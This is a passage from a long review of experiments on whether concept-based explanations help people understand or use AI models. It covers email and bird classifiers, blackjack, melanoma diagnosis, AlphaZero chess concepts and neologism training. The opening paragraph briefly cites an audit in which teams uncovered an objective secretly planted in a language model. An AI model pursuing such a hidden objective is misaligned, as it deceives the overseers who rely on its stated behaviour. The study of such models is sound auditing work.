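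How much the named features contributed is unclear. Marks and colleagues didn't randomly assign which teams could use them, and the successful teams also had training documents that explicitly described the graders' preferences. To measure the features' effect, one would have to give several teams the same documents and withhold the features from half of them. Kenny and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that explanations added to a finished model are often capable. The audit shows that people can find a planted objective when they have such explanations and many other resources, including the training documents.

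### Where concepts helped

| Experiment | Task | Comparison | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny and colleagues, 2026 | Say why a car stopped | The same people before seeing concepts | 39 | Beliefs improved for 35 |
| Kenny and colleagues, 2026 | Predict a car in surprising clips | Speed and steering | 99 | Better with concepts (*d* = 0.61) |
| Kenny and colleagues, 2024 | Reject a driver's wrong belief | A general sentence | 120 | Agreement of 3.37 against 5.46 |
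| Sreedharan and colleagues | Solve a puzzle | Heat maps | 48 | 44 seconds against 134 |
| Sixt and colleagues | Identify relevant attributes | Sorted pictures | 130 in these two groups | 32% correct against 81% |
| Grobrügge and colleagues | Match regions to concepts | Two older discovery methods | 41 | 70% correct against 43% and 31% |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Judge whether a model is reliable | Heat maps, training pictures or predictions alone | 200 | Concepts helped only with visible cues that people knew about |
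| Marks and colleagues | Find a planted objective | No separate test of features | 4 teams | 3 teams succeeded |

In the clearest successes, someone had listed the right concept before the experiment began. Motional's engineers had labelled scenes with nearby vehicles, and the students who played Sokoban had mentioned the switch. The participants then had to connect a familiar word with something in front of them. They usually failed when they had to work out the concept from highlighted pictures or think of it themselves. The experiment with wolves and huskies is an exception, but snow in the background is very easy to notice.

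How strongly the concept is related to the outcome matters at least as much. In Sokoban, the switch completely determines whether the box moves. The concepts that misled people about the block animals were only weakly related to the network's answers, and a good name probably couldn't have made up for that.

The studies in which named concepts helped also compared them with less informative alternatives. People who saw only the car's speed couldn't work out what the planner had recognised, whereas people who saw 50 sorted pictures could find most of the relevant attributes on their own. If the comparison group in the driving study had seen a dozen clips of the car stopping and not stopping near parked vehicles, they might have worked out the reason too. The fairest comparison in which named concepts did better is the Sokoban study, which had 48 participants and measured how well they played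 the game.

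## Experiments on decisions made with a model's help

People who consult a model are usually not trying to predict its output. They want to make a decision of their own, such as whether an email is safe to answer or a mole is cancerous, and the model gives them advice that may be wrong. When there are two options, their accuracy depends on how they treat right and wrong advice:

$$\text{accuracy} = mR + (1-m)W$$

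Here *m* is the share of cases in which the model is right, *R* is the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and *W* is the share of its wrong answers that she rejects. If the model is right 80% of the time, an explanation that raises *W* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds two percentage points to her accuracy. She loses that gain if the explanation also makes her doubt more of the right answers, so that *R* falls from 0.9 to 0.875.

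### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct.

The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. The first group had no help from the model, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third group saw the answer and six boxes showing which concepts the model had detected. The fourth group saw the same information and could also click on the boxes to change a concept and see whether the model's answer changed. The instructions for the last two groups listed which three concepts pointed to each answer, but not how much each concept counted.

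| Percentage of correct answers | All emails | All birds | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 76 | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| Label-only support | 81 | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
| Displayed concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
| Interactive concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |
| Interactive concepts, without people who never changed one | – | 86 | 91 | 65 |

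The figures marked "about" follow from the averages in the two columns to their left, and rounding could shift them by up to five points.

With all participants included, neither concept condition differed significantly from label-only support in either study. In the bird study, both concept conditions were significantly better than no support, and label-only support was not. This doesn't show that concepts are better than a label, because the differences of three and four points between the concept conditions and label-only support could easily be due to chance.

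Displaying concepts helped most clearly on emails that the model misclassified. People who saw only the model's label classified 55% of these emails correctly, while people who saw the concepts classified 68% correctly (*p* = .047). The model misclassified only a fifth of the emails, so the 13-point gain adds less than three points to overall accuracy. People with no support did about as well on these emails as people who saw concepts, so the concepts seem only to have offset the influence of the wrong label. The result is also fragile, because the interactive group saw the same boxes but did not do significantly better on these emails than the label-only group.

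The bird study did not repeat this result. People who saw concepts accepted more of the model's right answers than people with no support, but they rejected only about half of its wrong ones. People with no support got roughly 69% of the photographs the model got wrong right, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .058).

The researchers also excluded 209 of the bird study's 551 recruits, 196 of them for failing attention checks. Among those who failed, 130 had no support and only 9 had interactive concepts. The unaided people who remained may have been unusually careful, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it is. To make up for these exclusions, the researchers stopped assigning people to groups at random after the first 400, but the results were the same for those 400 alone.

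### People who changed the concepts

About a third of the people with interactive concepts (36% in the email study and 35% in the bird study) never changed a concept. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the bird study, accuracy with interactive concepts rose from 83% to 86%, which was just significantly better than with label-only support (*p* = .049). Most of this advantage came from photographs the model got right, where people with interactive concepts scored 91%, compared with 85% for those with label-only support. This difference added almost five points to overall accuracy. On photographs the model got wrong, the lead of about ten points was not significant and added only two points to overall accuracy.

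People who bother to click on boxes may also look harder at the birds, and the researchers did not remove the least engaged people from the label-only group in the same way. Bogani and colleagues accept that this self-selection may explain part of the result, but they think it is unlikely to explain all of it, because excluding the same kind of people in the email study did not bring a comparable improvement.

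This reply is weak because the exclusion moved the email results in the same direction. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.15 times as high with interactive concepts as with label-only support before the exclusion, and 1.41 times as high after it. For the birds, the ratio rose from 1.39 to 1.89. Only the 1.89 is statistically significant, but the two studies do not differ enough to rule out self-selection. Motivation may also matter more for unfamiliar birds than for emails, which most people sort every day.

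The paper's supplement has better evidence that clicking helps. Among people who changed at least one concept, the odds of identifying a bird correctly were 2.9 times as high on photographs where they made a change as on the others. This analysis adjusts for differences in ability between people, so it largely compares each person's answers with their other answers. However, people may have made changes on the photographs they examined most closely, and the closer examination could explain the higher odds. To test whether clicking itself helps, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some people to check every concept before they answer.

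In the email study, people were no more accurate when they changed a concept (82%) than when they didn't (83%). Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when people are unsure of the answer and the concepts are easy to identify. Both conditions are plausible, but the two studies differed in both, so comparing them cannot show which one mattered.

Correcting all of the model's concepts could also raise its accuracy much more for the birds than for the emails. The model's final step identified all 59 test birds when it was given the true concepts, but only 81.4% of them when it used the concepts the model had detected. For the emails, accuracy was 93% with the true concepts and 92.3% with the detected ones.

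Wrongly detected concepts were also harder to spot for emails than for birds. When two of the researchers labelled the items themselves, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts and 74% of the email concepts. Participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected bird concepts and 5% of the right ones, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. Some email detectors were very poor. The one for attachment requests found only 7% of the emails that contained such a request, so its box was nearly always grey.

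People with interactive concepts were more confident about the birds than people with no support, but no more confident than people with label-only support. Overall trust in the model did not differ between the three kinds of support. People who had changed concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the model could do better than a human novice, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes.

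### Blackjack players and skin specialists

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier, smaller studies. In the first, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack while a concept bottleneck model suggested moves. The concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. The researchers counted a move as correct if a standard strategy guide recommended it. They compared eight groups of 13 people, half with an accurate model and half with one that was right about 81% of the time.

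| Blackjack players | Agreed with the model | Chose the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, suggestion only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate model, with concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model, suggestion only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate model, with concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Seeing concepts made people agree with the model more often and choose slightly better moves. The difference in accuracy was significant only in a one-tailed test (*p* = .042), which assumes in advance that concepts cannot do harm. A two-tailed test would give about .08. Other groups could change the concepts with sliders, and players who did so agreed with the model more often but did not choose significantly better moves. Furby and colleagues warn that interaction can lead people to trust a model too much.

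In the second study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology decided whether each of ten skin images showed melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. The model was right on seven. All of them saw concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" and could change them, so the study cannot show whether the concepts helped. They agreed with the model 82% of the time when they changed no concept, and with its original answer 66% of the time when they changed one.

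Furby and colleagues regard the 66% as a sign of well-judged trust because it is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. But the two rates can be close even when doctors accept many of the model's wrong answers. If the model gets seven of ten images right, a doctor who accepts five of the right answers and two of the three wrong ones agrees with it 70% of the time but gets only six images right. In the experiment, the doctors who changed concepts were about as accurate (78.6%) as those who did not (78.0%).

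The doctors' changes mostly made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answers, and only 14 of 93 changes altered an answer. When Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones in simulations, the answers usually improved. Real users typically changed only two or three concepts per image, and not necessarily the ones with large weights.

### Diagnosing melanoma

Most explainable systems for skin cancer mark regions of the image. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on these explainable systems. Of those papers, 17 used explanations based on images, and only 8 used explanations based on concepts that dermatologists know.

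Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, argue that doctors can misread an explanation that only marks a region of the image. A doctor who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the system relied on it, although it may have relied on a ruler or a pen mark in the same place. The researchers therefore trained a system on dermatologists' own explanations, so that it names the characteristics it has detected and shows where they are.

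Chanda and colleagues tested a system that explains its diagnoses in a three-phase study with 116 clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. Compared with a conventional system that gave only a diagnosis, the explanations significantly increased the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Chanda and colleagues do not list greater accuracy among these benefits. This matters because a doctor who becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis may not ask for a second opinion.

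A follow-up study did find more accurate diagnoses with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with only the system's diagnosis and then with its explanations as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a doctor identifies correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations (*p* = .013). The gain is small, equal to less than half an image per doctor. Accuracy improved for 34 doctors, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

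The doctors saw the same images in both phases and always received the explanations in the second. Some doctors may have improved because they saw the images again. A comparison group that saw the images twice without explanations would show how much the second look contributes.

Cameras also recorded where the doctors looked. Their eyes paused more often when an image was difficult or when they disagreed with the system, which Chanda and colleagues take as a sign of greater mental effort. Unlike ratings of trust, eye movements do not depend on what participants think the researchers want to hear. But eye movements do not show whether the explanation helped to resolve the disagreement.

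### Noticing a wrong concept

If the bird model misses the stripes on a Savannah sparrow's chest, someone who sees a grey box for "striped chest" can check it against the photograph, but someone who sees only the label has no sign that anything went wrong.

The true concepts were enough to identify every test bird, so when the model gave a wrong answer, at least one box should nearly always have been wrong too. Yet people who could only look at the boxes rejected no more of the wrong answers than people who were shown only the model's label. Perhaps they didn't notice the wrong boxes, or noticed them but couldn't tell whether they were serious enough to change the answer.

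In *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked people to identify species of wild bee from photographs with a model's help. Everyone saw the model's answer, and one group also saw which concepts it had detected, such as "fuzzy orange" or "smooth shiny dark brown". For two of the ten photographs, the model's answer was wrong and the concepts fitted the wrong species. The 34 people who saw concepts followed 23.5% of the wrong answers, and the 41 who saw only the model's answer followed 29.3%.

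The percentages correspond to 16 of 68 answers and 24 of 82, and a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. It therefore does not establish Chiaburu and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations help people identify wrong predictions. Overall, people shown concepts got 8.24 photographs right on average and people not shown them got 8.05, a difference that could also easily arise by chance.

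A visible error can also make people reject a right answer. Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect in photographs that their model had identified correctly. When people could only look at the concepts, each additional wrong concept multiplied their odds of giving the right answer by 0.72. When they could change the concepts, the odds did not fall. The two conditions differed significantly (*p* = .042), but the effect of wrong concepts was not significant in either condition alone. If the difference is real, it is probably because people who change a wrong concept see that the model's answer often stays the same.

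The opposite danger arises when the list looks right, as with the genuine notice from the IT department. Checking its concepts can only strengthen the impression that the filter is right to flag it, because people agree more readily when an explanation matches their intuitions, as Chen and colleagues found. Concepts can therefore help people reject a wrong answer when the model has misread the case, but make them more likely to accept one when the model has read the case correctly and the concepts leave out what matters.

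### Better decisions without better understanding

Concepts may improve people's decisions without helping them understand the model any better. In the bird study, everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the two concept groups received a list of six features that distinguish the species, with pictures showing where to look. Someone could use this list as a short field guide to identify sparrows and ignore the model. To find out what the explanations contribute, an experimenter would have to give the same list to people who get only labels from the model.

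People can also make better decisions just by deferring to a model more often, as the blackjack players with the accurate model may have done. Bogani and colleagues did not ask participants to predict the model's answer to a new item or to say what would change that answer, so their study measured decisions but not understanding.

Understanding can also improve while decisions stay the same. A reader may know why the filter flags the IT notice and still need other evidence, such as the sender's address, to decide whether it is genuine. Bogani and colleagues removed the senders' addresses from their emails because participants could otherwise have classified the emails without paying attention to the concepts. This made the test of the concepts cleaner, but it also removed evidence that people would normally have and the model lacked. At work, a reader who knew that the filter ignores the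 sender could check the address herself and overrule the filter.

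## Teaching people concepts that a model has and they lack

Readers of the email filter's explanation already know what a deadline or an attachment is, but a model may also use features for which people have no word. Suppose one activation is high whenever an email thanks the reader for something she hasn't agreed to do, as in "thank you for confirming your details today". "Gratitude" would be the wrong label, because the activation is low for ordinary thank-you notes. The full description is accurate but clumsy. Other features might take a paragraph to describe, or nobody might manage to describe them at all.

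Someone explaining such a model may therefore find that familiar words misdescribe it and that no existing word is accurate. She could instead try to teach the reader a new concept. Been Kim, who in 2017 proposed translating a network's activations into concepts people already have, is also an author of the main studies of this alternative.

### Finding concepts in a chess program

Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because programs play it better than any person. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for concepts that people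 don't have.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Like Kim's earlier method, the study treats a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations, but nobody can supply examples of an unknown concept. Schut and colleagues instead compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from the same search. They looked for the *v* with the smallest total size that scores the preferred continuation at least as high at every step *t*:

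$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every } t$$

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the worse continuation. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations over two steps are (2, 1) and (3, 1) along the preferred continuation, and (1, 1) and (1, 2) along the worse one. A *v* of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so suppose the preferred continuation must score at least 1 higher. Both (1, 1) and (1, 0) achieve this, and the method picks (1, 0) because its entries add up to less, so the concept depends only on the first unit.

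The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which probably involve something the program learned late. They also compared how many independent directions the activations cover in AlphaZero's games and in human games. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. This is a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, but it does not show that the extra directions are useful ideas.

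Most candidate concepts failed one of two tests. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

For novelty, they measured how well *v* can be rebuilt from directions found in human games and from directions found in AlphaZero's games:

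$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

If *v* is (0.6, 0.8), and human games supply only the direction (1, 0) while AlphaZero's supply only (0, 1), the squared error is 0.64 using the human direction and 0.36 using AlphaZero's, so the novelty is 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests. A concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also pass, because the score reflects the games people have played, not everything they know.

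One of the surviving concepts shows how hard these ideas are to name. In one position, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a small pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. In another position, the same concept led to a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals. They say this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what makes the two positions examples of one concept.

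### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title took part. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

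| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The last column was calculated from the counts, but the paper gives +6 for the fourth player. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. That cannot be right, because whole-number changes with these totals give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests.

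A player's score on a single concept is weak evidence of whether she learned it. Suppose she has a one-in-four chance of solving any puzzle, the average before teaching, and learns nothing. With four puzzles before and four after, her score on a concept will rise about a third of the time, fall about a third of the time and otherwise stay the same. Eight rises and two falls are better than chance would predict, but the scores don't show which of the 13 concepts the players learned.

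The study also had no control group. The players may have improved because they learned that these puzzles have surprising answers and began to look for quiet, unnatural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for players who search for such moves all the time. They did include a comparison when they tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. They trained another copy of that network on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved less than the copy trained on a concept. But the copy trained on a concept also did better on random positions, so some of what it learned was not specific to the concept.

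Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the researchers could have made a similar comparison with people by also testing each player on another player's concepts. If a player had improved as much on those concepts as on the ones she had studied, she would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

### Learning an idea without being able to state it

People can learn to sort things correctly without being able to say how, as the experiments with striped discs showed, and the chess players may have done the same. They could not have memorised the solutions to new puzzles, so their correct answers are evidence that they learned something beyond the examples. But a player can find AlphaZero's move for her own reasons, and the study did not test whether she groups positions the way *v* does.

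*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes directly testing whether a person has learned a machine's concept by showing her new cases and asking whether the concept applies to each. A chess player, for example, would see a new position and predict whether it is an example of the concept. If she can do this reliably, she has learned the concept, even if she can't describe it. But if she can't describe it, she can teach it to a colleague only by showing more examples, and she can't use it to explain another move.

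Donald Michie set a related standard in 1988, that what a machine communicates should measurably improve a person's performance beyond what she could achieve without it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends this standard for AI systems that do research. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applies it by comparing people who study examples of a task with people who study the machine's explanations. Both groups then solve new cases without their study material, and the difference between their average scores is the effect of the explanations. According to the paper's subtitle, explanations generated by language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching people the strategy for the task. The grandmasters in the chess study resemble the group that studies examples, because they saw AlphaZero's solutions without an explanation of the idea behind them.

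Another design tests both performance and the ability to state an idea. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), people in a chain learn a task from earlier participants and write down their strategies. Some chains include an AI player at the start, while others consist only of people. The researchers predicted that people in the chains with AI would perform better and describe the machine's counterintuitive strategy more often. A comparable study of chess could test whether the grandmasters' improvement can be passed on to someone who has never seen AlphaZero's games.

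### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new shared words. They assume that people and models have different concepts, even where the same word seems to fit both. If researchers find a unit that responds to positive film reviews and call it a "sentiment" unit, they will expect it to respond to everything people call sentiment. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, reminds them that they still have to find out what the unit responds to.

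A good word also has a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys little information. Hewitt and colleagues think that explanations of models need concepts between these extremes, more general than a list of activations and more informative than a test score. People can also combine words. Someone who knows "house" can understand "houseboat", and someone who had learned a word for premature thanks could use it to ask whether an email contains both premature thanks and a deadline.

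The most direct objection is that people can describe anything new by combining existing words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may always be possible but reply that it can be too long to use. The choice then depends on whether a new word saves more time than it takes to learn. If learning it takes 20 minutes and each use saves 10 seconds of reading, the reader breaks even after 120 uses. A fraud analyst would reach that number quickly, but someone asking why the filter flagged one email would be better off with the description. The experiment by Lage and colleagues, in which new terms slowed people down more than repeated ones, is consistent with this trade-off.

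Others expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve. AlphaZero's network contains human concepts, which gives this view some support. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a model that surpasses people must contain knowledge they lack, so the gap will probably widen. This is plausible for chess, but a program could also win by calculating further with familiar concepts, and its results alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

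Hewitt and colleagues' argument about the right level of detail also has a weakness. Ordinary words reach a useful level because many speakers try them out and drop the ones that don't help. A word that a researcher coins for a direction in a network hasn't been tested this way. They also acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. The term "sentiment-M" keeps a reader from making a false inference, but she can't use it to make correct ones until she learns what it covers.

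### Training a new word

One proposed method, neologism learning, adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training changes only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They added a request such as "Give me a ~ answer" to ordinary questions, where ~ stands for the new word. Each question came with a preferred answer that showed the target behaviour, such as being one sentence long, and a rejected answer typical of the model. Training made the preferred answers more likely. They used 2,100 training examples per word and tested on 100 other questions.

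They then asked the model what the new word meant. For a word trained on wrong answers, it produced a description of answers that lack completeness, coherence or meaning, although no such description was in the training examples. A fluent description can be invented, so the researchers checked it by putting it into the request in place of the word. They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples it closed:

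$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word or description} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

| Target behaviour | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
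| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions worked almost as well as the words on average, though a more powerful model wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. For wrong answers, however, the check only measures whether an answer is wrong, so it can't distinguish nonsense from a complete but incorrect answer. The description for this concept calls for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, and it scored above 100% because such answers are certainly wrong.

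A description can also change a model's behavior as intended but mean nothing to people. In an informal experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word whose training examples were one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to one sentence. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Someone who read that a model gives "lack answers" probably wouldn't expect short ones, even though the description had been tested on models.

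Most of the trained words stand for things people already have words for, such as flattery and brevity. One exception is a word for answers that would be more probable than a reference answer according to a stronger model, Gemini. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given this word, compared with 28% when given a few examples in the request instead. The researchers did not test whether a person could also learn to recognise these answers.

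The earlier position paper came somewhat closer to explaining a model to people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word on answers that Gemma itself had scored highly. Requests for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense produced effusive text that averaged 3.8 out of 5, while requests for the opposite produced answers that averaged 3.2 and could include refusals. A person can learn from this that the model gives refusals low scores, but she learns it by reading the answers and describing them in ordinary English.

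The experiments in both papers measured how models behave, so they show that researchers can teach a model a new word. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) also focuses on models, using the method to control them. Whether a coined word helps a person predict a model is an open question. Researchers could test this by teaching some people the word and others an equally accurate description.

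### Which concepts people can learn

Teaching concepts takes a lot of work even when it succeeds. The grandmasters studied four puzzles in depth for each concept, and their scores then improved by less than one puzzle in four. At that rate, a thousand concepts would require 4,000 difficult puzzles, and the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had millions of features. Someone has to choose the few concepts worth learning. The test with a student network helps only partly, because a network may learn easily from examples that mean nothing to a person.

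The learner also needs to know enough already. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they expected the concepts to lie just beyond what such players could do alone, a range the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. A club player who sees AlphaZero's quiet queen move may not understand why the obvious attack fails, and so may have nothing to connect the new idea to. The study offers no evidence about club players, and Schut and colleagues think such players may need a different kind of teaching.

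Some features may be impossible for anyone to learn to recognize. Ilyas and colleagues made slight alterations to pictures that helped a network tell cats from dogs, but people can't see these alterations, so learning a word for them wouldn't help a reader find them. A program could detect the pattern and display its name, and the reader could learn what usually follows when the name appears. She would then know something about the model's behaviour, but she would still depend on the program to tell her when the concept applies.

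Other features may consist of visible parts that interact in too many ways. Halford's academics did no better than chance when interpreting interactions between five variables, but people might learn to recognise such a feature by resemblance after seeing hundreds of examples. This makes it hard to show that a concept is unlearnable. The grandmasters had limited time and could not try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would reply. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future studies, and a player who fails after four puzzles might succeed with that kind of practice.
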